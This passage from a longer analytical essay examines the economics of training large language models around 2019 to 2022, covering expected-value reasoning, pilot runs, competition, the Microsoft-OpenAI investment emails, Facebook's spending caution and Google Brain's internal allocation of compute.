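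Silly mistakes reduce the value of a model by much more than their frequency suggests, because a user doesn't know in advance where they will be. OpenAI's researchers made this point about disinformation. If a program that posts propaganda is coherent 99% of the time, somebody still has to read everything to catch the other 1%. The same is true of a program that writes letters to customers. At Jones's estimate of 500 pages per dollar, GPT-3 could write a page for a fifth of a cent. If an employee on $30 an hour needs two minutes to check it, the checking costs a dollar, or 500 times as much as the writing. A cheaper model would therefore barely reduce the total. The checking cost would go away only if the model were reliable enough to use unchecked, and nobody could say how large a model that would take.

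Errors matter less in some kinds of work. One of Jones's commenters contrasted text with self-driving cars, where mistakes have very serious consequences, and pointed out that people can easily fix bad text. That is true of a first draft or a list of ideas, but less true of legal advice. So *V* depended on how much of the market was for work where errors matter less, which was hard to estimate because OpenAI had only begun offering customers access to GPT-3 in summer 2020.

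Running costs also reduce *V*, especially for firms with the most users. Suppose a search company has a model write a tenth of a page for each of a billion queries a day. At GPT-3's cost of a fifth of a cent per page, this comes to $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a model trained efficiently with a hundred times the compute would have about 29 times the parameters. If its running cost rises in proportion, the company would spend about $2.1 billion a year, twice what Jones imagined spending on the training. It would need to earn more than that from better answers before it recovered any of the training cost. It might reduce the running cost by distillation, training a small model to imitate the large one, but OpenAI noted that nobody had yet tried this with models of hundreds of billions of parameters.

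### How much of the value a developer could keep

Drug companies can spend heavily on research because a patent keeps competitors away for years. Jones pointed out that trained models had no comparable protection. A developer can keep its parameters secret, but it can't stop anyone from training a similar model. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design, its mixture of training text and the amount of compute used to train it, so any competent laboratory with enough chips could try to repeat the work.

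After OpenAI announced GPT-2, quite a few groups trained their own models of that size or larger. According to one of Jones's commenters, hobbyists did so twice with a little computing power donated by Google. The commenter said larger models would be harder to copy, and was unsure whether training them would become an open market or something like web search, where competing with Google gets no easier even though building a search engine gets cheaper every year. One could tell which from the number of GPT-3 competitors over the next year or two.

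As a rough illustration, suppose a new kind of language model is useful for ten years. Its developer has no competitors for the first year and can charge customers half of what the model is worth to them, but earns nothing after competitors arrive. If the model's value is the same every year, the developer keeps half of one tenth, or 5%, of the total. If the total is $1 trillion, the developer earns $50 billion, and the model is an excellent investment.

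But new technologies usually create little value at first. If the value doubles every year instead, the first year contains only 1/1,023 of the ten-year total, and the developer's share drops to about 0.05%, which is less than $500 million of the same trillion dollars. A firm could be right that language models would create a trillion dollars of value, be first to market, and still lose money on a $1 billion training run because most of the value came after imitators entered the market.

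Branwen makes a more general version of this point in *Timing Technology*. He observes that many past visionaries correctly predicted what would happen, but that acting on their forecasts at the time would have been unwise. Successful startups often follow many others that failed with much the same idea, and they succeed because they act at the right moment. A firm could therefore believe in scaling and reasonably conclude that 2020 was too early to spend a billion dollars on it.

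### The seventy per cent that Google was wrong

The formula makes it easier to judge the exchange under Jones's post about whether Google was right. *All of Ilverin the Stupid and Offensive's Comments + Replies*, a forum page that collects the commenter's posts, shows that Jones wrote the reply. He granted the 30% chance that Google was right and argued that the other 70% justified spending a billion dollars.

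Taken literally, this is *p* = 0.7, *V* = $1 trillion, *s* = 1 and *C* = $1 billion. But the argument doesn't need a developer that keeps all the value. The break-even line is where *p* × *V* × *s* = *C*, so for a $1 billion project the developer must expect to keep $1 billion divided by *p*:

| Chance of success (*p*) | Value the developer must keep (*V* × *s*) | Needed share of $1 trillion | Needed share of $100 billion | Needed share of $10 billion |
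| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | $1.4 billion | 0.14% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 20% | $5 billion | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 2% | $50 billion | 5% | 50% | Impossible |

If the project has a 70% chance of success, it is profitable on very modest assumptions. A developer could break even by capturing about 0.14% of a trillion-dollar market, or 14% of a $10 billion one. The reply is much stronger than its literal version suggests.

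Its weak point is still the 70%, which is only the chance that massive scale would prove useful within about five years. A particular $1 billion project needs more than this to go right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hundredfold increase is the size needed, a 50% chance that the engineers get it to work, and a 25% chance of arriving before three equally good competitors. Multiplied by 0.7, these give a chance of just under 2%, which puts the project near the bottom row of the table. The developer would have to keep about $57 billion to break even. A firm may not need to be first, and leaving out that factor raises the chance to 7% and lowers the requirement to about $14 billion, or 1.4% of a trillion-dollar market.

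So a firm that took the trillion-dollar figure seriously should probably have gone ahead even at fairly low odds of success, as long as it expected to keep a few per cent of that value. A firm that thought a good language model was worth $10 billion in total should have refused unless it was fairly confident of both success and a large share. The two sides agreed on the 30% but differed, without saying so, about *V*, which neither could measure.

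Ilverin had also asked whether a developer that spent $20 billion on compute to train a useful system, such as a self-driving car, could make enough profit to cover that cost before competitors caught up. Jones did not answer. At a 70% chance of success, the developer would need to keep about $29 billion if it succeeded to break even. Spending $1 billion is a good bet for a wide range of values, but the range is much narrower at $20 billion, and nobody in 2020 knew which of the two a transformative model would cost.

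### Why a test can be worth more than the full run

The formula treats the decision as now or never, but a firm can usually wait. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, shows that waiting has value whenever a firm can't get its money back, is unsure of the result and will know more later. Investing now gives up the chance to decide with better information, so a project should do more than break even before a firm commits to it.

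A training run fits all three conditions. The firm can reuse the chips, but it can't recover the computing time or the researchers' work. For example, a $1 billion run might have a 20% chance of bringing in $3 billion for its developer and an 80% chance of bringing in nothing. Its expected revenue is $600 million, so going ahead immediately loses $400 million on average.

Now suppose that a $50 million pilot shows beforehand whether the big run will succeed. In the 80% of cases where the big run would fail, the firm stops and loses $50 million. In the other 20%, it spends the $1 billion, receives $3 billion and makes $2 billion before subtracting the cost of the pilot. The average gain is 0.2 × $2 billion − $50 million, or $350 million. The pilot turns a bad investment into a good one, with the same technology and odds, because the firm no longer spends $1 billion on runs that fail.

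Real pilots are less informative. If this pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, the plan is still worth about $110 million on average. If its accuracy is below about 71%, the plan isn't worth doing.

| Plan | Average profit |
| --- | --- |
| Start the $1 billion run now | −$400 million |
| $50 million pilot that is always right, then decide | +$350 million |
| $50 million pilot that is right 80% of the time, then decide | +$110 million |
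| Do nothing | $0 |
| Wait for somebody else to publish the answer, then decide | +$400 million |

Rational doubt thus predicts small tests rather than none, except when a firm can read a competitor's results for free, as in the last row. OpenAI gave Google, Microsoft and Facebook such results when it published GPT-3's scores, failures and scaling curves. A firm that waited for the paper saved the cost of the experiment, and could save again by waiting for whatever OpenAI learned from its first customers.

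Waiting also makes the run cheaper. One of Jones's commenters mentioned that designers of specialised AI chips were claiming improvements of 100 to 1,000 times within ten years. The commenter didn't know how seriously to take these claims, but even a 100-fold improvement, spread evenly over the decade, would cut the cost of a $1 billion run to about $630 million after one year. A firm would need a good reason to spend the extra $370 million to start early.

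The main reason to skip the pilot would be the prize for being first, which Jones's reply relied on, but this reason applies only to a firm that is already fairly confident of success. Suppose the chance of success is 70% instead of 20%. Running now is worth $1.1 billion on average and running the perfect pilot first is worth $1.35 billion, so the pilot is still better if the delay loses nothing. But if a competitor's head start would cut the $3 billion prize to less than about $2.64 billion, the firm should skip the pilot. At 20%, going straight to the full run loses money on average, so the firm should run the pilot first even if the delay cuts the prize by more than half.

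Pilots can also mislead firms about language models in particular, because small training runs predicted a large model's loss quite well but not its few-shot learning. A firm that tested a model a tenth the size of GPT-3 might have seen little of what made GPT-3 interesting and concluded that scaling was running out, much as Branwen had after seeing T5 and Turing-NLG. Compared with GPT-2, T5 was about eight times as large and GPT-3 more than a hundred times as large. The laboratories were running the tests we would expect if they rationally doubted the returns, but those tests may have been too small to give the right answer.

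If all firms behave this way, each may wait for another to run the test. This is a minor problem in the example, because a firm that runs the pilot itself still makes $350 million and would rather do that than have no answer. The problem is worse when the test has to be nearly as large as the full project, or when competitors can immediately see and use the result. The firm that tests then pays for it but shares the benefit, and a company in OpenAI's position, with less to lose than its rivals, is the most likely to go first.

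### When society loses although no firm makes a mistake

A firm gains only the share *s* of *V* that it keeps, but society also gains what users and imitators receive, so the sensible test for society is *p* × *V* − *C*. A $1 billion model might have a 50% chance of creating $50 billion of value, of which the developer would keep 3%. The firm would expect $750 million back and lose $250 million on average, so every firm would be right by its own accounts to turn the project down. The opportunity would then go unused, although society would gain $24 billion on average from taking it.

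In 1959 the economist Richard Nelson argued that basic research often produces results useful mainly to someone other than the firm that paid for it, so profit-seeking firms do less of it than would be good for everyone. He added that a firm with many kinds of product has more reason to pay for research, because it is more likely to find a use for an unexpected result. This second point weakens rational doubt as a justification for Google's low spending on training in 2020. Google could hope to use a better language model in search, advertising, email, translation and its cloud business, none of which OpenAI had.

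Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962 why selling the knowledge directly doesn't solve the problem. A buyer can't judge what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for nothing. OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-3. Its most valuable finding was that a hundredfold increase in size worked, and the company could hardly attract customers or researchers without revealing this to competitors too. Arrow also thought that firms would tend to avoid risky research because they can't insure themselves against its failure, though this seems a minor problem for companies with tens of billions to spend.

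David Teece argued in 1986 that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit often goes to the firm that owns what is needed to bring it to customers, such as factories, a sales force or a trusted brand. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner, but competitors with stronger medical businesses soon took most of the market. If language models followed that pattern, the large technology firms had a higher *s* than OpenAI, because they owned the data centres and the products people already used. But the same advantage made it safer for them to wait, since a firm that expects to win even if it comes second can let another firm take the risk of going first.

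Private value can also exceed social value. Some of a developer's profit may come from customers it takes from competitors, which brings little or no benefit to society. A model that creates $50 billion of value for its users may also harm other people, and that harm should be subtracted before counting the value as an unused opportunity. A low *s* implies that firms will tend to spend less than users would want, but not that more spending in 2020 would have been good overall.

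### Whether replacing human-run systems pays enough for everyone

Jones answered the objection about competition by arguing that replacing "legacy, human-driven systems" would be enough incentive to fund many companies' research programmes. On this view, *V* was so large that even a small *s* would justify the funding.

Whether this works depends on how the firms compete. In Augustin Cournot's model, a standard one in economics, several identical firms each decide how much to sell, and the price adjusts until demand matches their combined output. With a straight-line demand curve, each of *n* firms keeps 2/(*n* + 1)² of the market's potential value. That share is half for a single firm, 22% each for two firms, 5.6% each for five and 1.7% each for ten. At Jones's 70% chance of success, a $1 billion run pays if a firm keeps at least 1.4% of a $100 billion market. Ten firms can therefore train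 their own models and all expect a profit, while users receive more than four-fifths of the value. In a $10 billion market, only two firms could do so. On these assumptions, Jones was right if the market was really worth $100 billion.

Firms do much worse if customers regard the models as interchangeable and buy the cheapest. Two firms are then enough to push the price down to the cost of running the model, so neither recovers its training budget. Replacing more human work raises *V*, but that doesn't help the firms because customers get all of the gain.

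Cournot's model of competition probably fits the first few years better. It applies to markets where firms can't expand quickly, and the chip shortage Jones expected would keep prices above running costs for a while. A firm that uses a model to replace its own human-run systems also keeps the savings at least until its competitors cut their costs too. Jones was less confident about the longer term. He thought that if models grew another thousandfold beyond the $1 billion stage, commoditization would become the binding constraint on private investment, unless AI made possible companies far larger than any that existed, or governments took over the funding as the United States had done with the Apollo programme.

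The market for the first billion-dollar model was limited to the human-run systems where the model was reliable enough to work without a person checking each page, or where the checking was much cheaper than the original work. In July 2020 a firm could see plenty of demonstrations but very few cases that met either condition.

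## What firms knew about revenue from language models, 2019 to 2022

A firm that sets its training budgets by expected profit has to estimate what a model will earn. In 2019 there were almost no sales on which to base an estimate. OpenAI had paying customers from the summer of 2020, and their payments were the closest thing to a market test of large language models until ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Microsoft's executives argued about funding OpenAI in emails that court cases have since made public, and Facebook's head of AI publicly explained his own caution. Their reasons differ considerably, and only some concern revenue.

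### OpenAI's sales before ChatGPT

In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected customers through an application programming interface, which let developers' software send text to the model and receive replies for a fee. By March 2021 OpenAI counted more than 300 applications that used it. In AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, the model made up the story during play. Microsoft licensed GPT-3 in September 2020 and, according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), used it in Power Apps, its tool for making simple business software. A version of OpenAI's language model trained on computer code became the basis of Copilot, a programming assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Mistakes do fairly little harm in most of these uses, since a player can ignore a silly turn in the story and a programmer can reject a bad suggestion.

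The 2020 tax return that OpenAI filed covers only its nonprofit parent, which took in about $3.5 million and spent $13.0 million. A separate company sold access to GPT-3, so the $3.5 million is no guide to what customers paid. The reports for 2022 are more useful, and they agree fairly well. Kahn saw company documents that projected revenue of just under $30 million for the year. The Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024) gave $28 million, and Fortune (2023), citing unnamed sources, about $35 million. The documents also projected OpenAI's costs:

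| OpenAI in 2022 (projected) | Millions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Revenue | just under 30 |
| Computing and data | 416.45 |
| Staff | 89.31 |
| Other operating expenses | 38.75 |

The three costs add up to $544.5 million, the same as the net loss projected in the documents. Either that loss doesn't account for revenue and should be about $515 million, or one of the costs is already net of revenue. In either case, customers paid for about a twentieth of what OpenAI spent. Woo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI's Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT* that the loss had roughly doubled from the year before, so OpenAI probably lost around $270 million in 2021.

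These figures support caution about very large projects but not about projects of GPT-3's size. Revenue of $30 million in one year is two to five times what outsiders estimate the whole GPT-3 project cost, which is $6 million to $15 million. A developer could plausibly have earned that back, but it's hard to be sure because the computing figure combines running the models for customers with training new ones, and some of the revenue came from later models. At the same rate, a $1 billion project would have taken more than thirty years to recover its cost, even if the model had cost nothing to run.

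An executive at a larger firm could also have read too much into OpenAI's low sales. Fortune noted that OpenAI still considered itself mainly a research organization and had concentrated on the technology, not on making money from it. OpenAI was a small company selling to other firms' developers, while Google could have put a similar model into products that already had more than a billion users. The model was probably worth a good deal more to a company like Google than OpenAI was earning from it.

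Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, testified in a lawsuit that Sam Altman had told employees in 2022 that the company needed $100 million of revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI enlarged its sales team in response, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. It then earned less than a third of the target. Microsoft invested anyway in January 2023. By then, ChatGPT had been out for eight weeks and the two companies had been negotiating since the previous summer, so it is unclear whether the missed target would otherwise have stopped the deal.

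Even OpenAI did not foresee what would sell. Early testers of ChatGPT weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company switched to chatbots for particular professions, found it lacked the right data, and went back to the general one. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Kahn that he hadn't known whether it would work, and Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement it caused. If the people selling the model were this unsure in late 2022, an executive at Google or Facebook could hardly have forecast revenue confidently in 2020.

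### Why Microsoft refused OpenAI in 2017 and invested in 2019

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded, and Microsoft has made public a written refusal to fund a large AI project, along with the reasons for it. GeekWire notes that the exhibits are a partial record chosen by Musk's side, so they may leave out more enthusiastic emails.

OpenAI had been running its research on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, under a 2016 agreement that gave it $60 million of computing for $10 million. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) describes what happened when Altman asked for more in August 2017. He wanted about $300 million of computing, at list prices, to build a program that could play the video game Dota 2 in teams of five, and he said OpenAI could pay for only part of it. Microsoft's executives discussed this until January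 2018, and their objections were of different kinds:

| Executive | Objection | What it concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Zander, head of Azure | The deal would need to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue | Profit |
| Satya Nadella, chief executive | He couldn't tell what the research was or how it would help Microsoft | Microsoft's share of the value |
| Kevin Scott, chief technology officer | OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" | Microsoft's share of the value |
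| Harry Shum, head of AI research | He had visited a year earlier and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" | Capability |

AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what people can do. Only Shum's objection in the table is clearly about whether the technology would work. Nadella even wrote that OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams or partners. Windows Central quotes Zander as requiring that the extra revenue come directly from the deal and that Microsoft be unable to get it "in a more efficient way". He set a threshold in dollars and compared the deal with other uses of the money, which is close to a textbook case of rational doubt.

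Microsoft was also worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott expected OpenAI to complain about Azure in public if it left, and Zander's worst case was that it would leave and then produce some big innovation with a competitor. They still didn't think keeping OpenAI was worth the price, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud. But the deal Microsoft turned down was for a program that played a video game, and it included no rights to the technology behind it. The emails don't show how the same people would have judged a language model offered on better terms in 2017.

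Less than two years later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. One reason appears in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), an email exchange made public in the American government's antitrust case against Google. On 12 June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had been wrong to be highly dismissive while the AI laboratories were competing at games. The laboratories had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

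Scott's main example was BERT-Large, a model with 340 million parameters. Google had given everyone the template, but Microsoft needed about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models before Microsoft caught up. Scott said one measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points because of models like BERT, and that Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

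This doesn't fit well with Andy Jones's account of the overhang. In *Are we in an AI overhang?* he wrote that executives only had to stop thinking of language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start counting the quarters until it made a profit. Microsoft's chief technology officer had stopped thinking of it that way a year before Jones's post, and Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, saying it explained well why he wanted the deal.

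Scott complained mostly about his own company. He wrote that Microsoft's core deep-learning teams were very small, that their ambitions had been constrained, and that they would need time to learn how to use more resources even if they got them. This is close to organizational inertia, and it weakens the premise that any rich firm could have built a much larger model whenever it liked, although perhaps not by much. In February 2020, eight months after the email, Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which had about 50 times as many parameters as BERT-Large. Microsoft therefore seems to have acquired the missing skills within months, at least for models up to that size.

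Scott and Hood also wrote a confidential memo that month asking Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion. According to GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony, they wrote that a program without OpenAI would be slow and risky because of Microsoft's gaps in experience and talent. They also wrote that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what equipment to build. Google already had this advantage from its own laboratories.

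The executives had seen the technology before they signed. David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI, describes the final pitch meeting in Latent Space's podcast interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He flew to Seattle with Altman and OpenAI's finance chief to meet Nadella, Scott and Hood. He presented the research and the path to AGI, then demonstrated a model slightly bigger than GPT-2 that OpenAI had finished only a day or two earlier. He had prepared examples that worked, but afterwards he had to let Nadella and Scott type in whatever they wanted. Luan doesn't mention any discussion of customers, though he was telling a short, funny story years later and may have left it out. Either way, OpenAI had no language-model sales to show in 2019.

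Microsoft committed about 65 times Jones's estimate of the cost of GPT-3 before OpenAI had sold any access to it, but most of the expected benefits didn't depend on selling a language model. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, got a commercial license to its technology, and had the option to invest a second billion. Hood wrote in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from Azure revenue. OpenAI would spend much of what it raised on computing, and some of that money would come back to Microsoft whether or not anybody bought the model. The deal reduced the cost of failure and gave Microsoft a larger share of any success, addressing the two complaints its executives had made in 2017.

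Belief in the technology mattered too. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead of making such a large bet on OpenAI. Nadella said in a deposition that he and Scott drove the decision because they had concluded OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. At the trial in May 2026, he told the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*, 2026). He said this after the investments had paid off and while Microsoft was a defendant, so the emails from 2019 are better evidence of what he thought then.

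Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. When Jones wrote that firms had overlooked the opportunity, Microsoft had already committed $1 billion to OpenAI, which was pursuing it. In March 2021, only nine months after the GPT-3 API opened, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, but it didn't disclose this until 2023. An outsider who looked only for large models with Microsoft's name on them would have missed most of its spending on language models.

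### Facebook and the experiments nobody could afford

Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, gave a different reason for holding back. In July 2019 he told a VentureBeat conference that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computing they could afford for one experiment, which worried him. VentureBeat (2019) also quoted him as saying that his teams still saw gains from more compute. He expected progress to continue more slowly, because the compute behind the best systems had been growing tenfold a year and nobody could keep that up.

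According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, a Facebook vice president told Wired in late 2019 that top AI experiments cost seven figures and that the cost was rising tenfold each year. He said it would not reach nine or ten figures because "it's not possible, nobody can afford that". He expected the field to hit a wall, and thought that in many areas it already had.

Taken literally, Pesenti's claim is about what companies could afford, and it's wrong. Facebook made a profit of $18.5 billion in 2019, so a $100 million experiment would have cost it about two days' profit. His point about the rate of growth was stronger. A $1 million experiment that grew tenfold every year would cost $100 billion after five years, more than any company could have paid. It follows that the growth couldn't go on forever, but not that it had to stop at around $10 million, and Pesenti seems to have conflated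 these two claims.

Pesenti may also have been thinking of his department's budget and not the company's. The head of an AI group has a fixed number of chips to divide among many researchers, so a single nine-figure experiment might well have been impossible. Someone would have had to ask Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, for the money and argue for what the result would be worth. Pesenti gave a cost but no estimate of the return, so his remarks are poor evidence for rational doubt about profit. They fit better with a manager who took the current level of spending for granted and looked for ways to do more with it. He told the conference that better software and hardware might matter more than brute force. VentureBeat gave the example of Pluribus, a poker program that Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University had trained with $150 of cloud computing.

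Facebook had at least stopped requiring research to serve a product. Mike Schroepfer, its chief technology officer, told Fortune (2020) that the company had long avoided research not tied directly to a product, and that setting up its AI laboratory in 2013 had been a big change. Yann LeCun, who founded the laboratory, gave it the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence. By 2019 Facebook had funded research with that goal for six years, so it did not need a sales forecast before it would fund an experiment.

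### Where GPT-3 fell on the trend in training costs

Pesenti took the tenfold annual growth from an OpenAI analysis of compute since 2012. Spending grew far more slowly. The Epoch AI and Stanford study that estimated GPT-3's hardware cost also found that the amortised cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. A $1 million experiment in 2019 would have grown to $14 million by 2022 at that rate, and to $1 billion at Pesenti's.

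GPT-3's cost was close to the slower trend for AI as a whole. The study estimated $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. At growth of 2.4 times a year, that implies about $3.4 million for May 2020. The same study put the hardware for GPT-3's whole development at $4 million, which leaves something like $3 million for the final run. This check is rough because it assumes that GPT-4 was itself on the trend. GPT-3 was a huge jump for language models, but AlphaGo Zero had already used about half as much compute.

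A smooth trend in spending doesn't show that developers were raising budgets sensibly as the evidence improved, because the trend would look just as smooth if they were all underspending by the same factor. Suppose a careful analyst in 2020 would have found a $100 million run worthwhile. A developer that started from GPT-3's cost of about $3 million and followed the trend would have reached $100 million about four years later, and the delay would not have been visible in the curve. Developers might also have followed a rule of thumb, such as asking for two or three times last year's budget, which produces steady growth whatever the returns are.

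The trend also tracks only the most expensive models, whoever trained them. The main data point for 2020 came from OpenAI, and Google, Facebook and Amazon could have spent nothing on language models that year without changing the trend. So it can't show that their budgets followed their own expected returns. It does count against one version of the overhang, in which costs stay flat for years while chips and ideas improve, then jump once somebody notices. Spending on the largest models had more than doubled every year since 2016, before GPT-3 drew attention to scaling.

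### Why Alphabet paid for Waymo

Uncertain revenue alone was not enough to keep budgets small at Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funded the self-driving car company Waymo. In 2019 the part of Alphabet that holds its longer-term ventures, including Waymo, lost $4.8 billion on revenue of $659 million. That loss was about 320 times Jones's estimate for the GPT-3 project. DeepMind also trained AlphaStar, a program that reached the top league of human players of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, although it had no obvious customers.

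Alphabet knew what Waymo would sell, so it could use taxi fares and drivers' pay to estimate how much the business might earn long before the cars worked. It could also judge progress by how far a car drove without a person taking over. Language models had no such measure of progress towards a product. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* guessed from public talks that Tesla was already spending well over $10 million on a training run for its driver-assistance software. Gwern Branwen replied that Tesla published nothing, so the figure is only a guess. If it is right, it would be consistent with firms accepting larger training budgets when they already know what the model is for.

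Alphabet would probably also have kept more of the value from Waymo than from a larger language model. A competitor copying Waymo would need cars, sensors, detailed maps, years of test driving and permission from regulators in each city, while one copying GPT-3 needed chips, text and OpenAI's paper. Alphabet could also pay for Waymo in stages, whereas a firm training a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 had to commit most of the money to one run. Waymo began in 2009 as a small project inside Google. When its costs grew into the billions, it brought in outside investors, starting in 2020, who shared the losses and put their own price on the company.

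These differences make Alphabet's choices look fairly consistent with a search for profit, but the same facts could also suggest that its leaders didn't believe in language models. They had believed in self-driving cars for a decade and kept funding them despite repeatedly missed deadlines. If they had felt the same about language models, they could have started small and added money in stages, as they did with the cars. Profitability doesn't explain this difference in patience very well, because neither venture was close to making money in 2019.

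AlphaStar is the better comparison for a model of GPT-3's size. DeepMind could justify it by the scientific result, the publicity and its help with recruiting. A language model would have brought several of the same benefits, along with some chance of improving search. In June 2019 Microsoft was watching BERT improve Google's search results, so Google must have known about the improvement earlier. Doubts about revenue could have stopped Google from spending $1 billion on a language model, but they are a weak explanation for why it didn't spend $15 million.

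## Why Google Brain did not build GPT-3 first

The way Google made decisions may explain why it passed up a $15 million language model, if doubts about revenue can't. Google Brain had published the transformer in 2017, and Google made its own AI chips, called TPUs, and ran them in its own data centres. At least one prominent researcher at Brain wanted to train a model several times the size GPT-3 turned out to be. OpenAI had far less money but still built GPT-3 first.

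This looks like organizational inertia, in which a firm fails to act on what some of its own people already know. Asking what would have changed the outcome helps distinguish inertia from the other explanations. A firm that doesn't believe in scaling needs better evidence that larger models work. A firm that has weighed the returns and decided against investing needs paying customers, cheaper chips or some protection from competitors. An inert firm could act on the evidence it already has if one person had the chips and the authority to use them.

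### Belief in scale at Google Brain

Google Brain started out by making neural networks much bigger, although Gwern Branwen thought it was too practical and short-term to bet on scaling. Jeff Dean, who co-founded the laboratory, described one of its first projects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Google's data centres had no GPUs, so the team spread a single network over 2,000 ordinary computers and trained it on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. By Dean's estimate, the network was about 50 times larger than any before it, and it led to a 60% relative improvement on a test with 20,000 categories of image. He concluded that Google should keep making networks larger. In a later interview, he recalled that the team's motto for six or seven years was "bigger model, more data, better results".

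Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, went further, publishing networks with up to 137 billion parameters for language modelling and translation with his colleagues in January 2017. He was soon talking about a trillion parameters. In 2025 he told Patel that predicting the next word had seemed to him the best problem in the world, because it was simple to state, there was almost unlimited text to train on, and solving it would require a system that could do "pretty much anything". He said this after language models had succeeded, but his papers from 2017 onwards are consistent with it.

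Brain also studied scale directly. In October 2019 Colin Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues presented T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, and asked what a researcher should do with four times as much compute. They tried training for longer, training a larger model and combining several models, and all three helped. In 2020 Or Sharir, Barak Peleg and Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs estimated that the whole T5 project, including all its experiments, may have cost $10 million at list prices, which is within the range of outside estimates for GPT-3. Google paid less than list price for its own chips, but it was clearly willing to run language projects of roughly this size.

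David Patterson, Dean and colleagues later published the amount of compute in the final runs of four large Google models and of GPT-3:

| Google model | Date of paper | Parameters | Compute, as a share of GPT-3's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | 13% |
| Meena, a chatbot | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | 36% |
| GShard, for translation | June 2020 | about 600 billion, mostly idle at any moment | 4% |
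| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | about 1.5 trillion, mostly idle at any moment | 26% |

GShard and Switch Transformer are sparse models, in which each large layer is split into many separate blocks and a small router sends each token through only one or two of them. Developers can therefore add parameters with almost no extra compute, so GShard could have more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and need a twenty-fifth of the compute. Dean has said he wanted models with trillions of parameters that use perhaps 1% to 10% of them at a time, so that they can store a lot of information and still take little compute to run. The low compute figures are consistent with Branwen's suspicion that sparse models learn less than dense ones of the same size.

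Google published the four models over fifteen months, and training them took 79% as much compute in total as OpenAI used for GPT-3 alone. So Brain had access to compute on that scale but divided it among a translator, a chatbot and two general text models.

Meena is the most surprising case. Google trained it on 1,024 TPUs for 30 days, going through the same 40 billion words about 164 times. With that compute, Google could have trained a model of about 62 billion parameters on as much text as OpenAI gave GPT-3. That would have been the largest dense language model at the time, and the scaling laws OpenAI published in the same month, January 2020, suggest it would have been a better use of the chips. But the Meena team was trying to make a good conversationalist and didn't have those laws when it planned the model.

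These models rule out the simplest form of the disbelief explanation, that nobody at Google thought bigger networks would be better. A narrower form is still possible. Brain's researchers generally built a language model and then trained it further for each task, such as translation or answering questions. They expected a larger model to do those tasks better, but they seem not to have expected few-shot learning, which surprised most other people in GPT-3 too.

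### The brain credit marketplace

David Luan left OpenAI for Google, where he led its work on large language models and helped lead Brain. He told Latent Space that while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, he woke up stressed every day because he assumed Shazeer was doing the same research with far more compute and would finish first. At Google he saw why this hadn't happened. Brain allocated its chips through an internal market its staff called the brain credit marketplace.

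According to Luan, each researcher received credits to spend on chips, whose price depended on supply and demand. One person's credits covered a normal experiment, but for a giant job a researcher had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thought Google should have given Shazeer half its TPUs, and that if it had, OpenAI would have lost.

A rule like this can block a large project that would benefit the laboratory, even when everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose that each researcher has credits for 10 chips and that a large model needs 200. The same 200 chips could run twenty small projects, each worth 1 unit of scientific credit to the person who runs it. The large model would be worth 100 units if it worked, and most of the staff think it has a 30% chance. Its expected value is therefore 30 units, compared with 20 for the small projects, so the laboratory should build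 it.

The project leader would get about half the recognition, and the other 19 people would share the rest, about 2.6 units each if the model works. At a 30% chance of success, joining is worth 0.8 units to each of them, less than the 1 unit they would get from their own project, so they would be right to refuse. If five colleagues instead put the chance at 80%, joining is worth 2.1 units to each of them, and they agree. The project then has six people's credits, enough for 60 of the 200 chips it needs.

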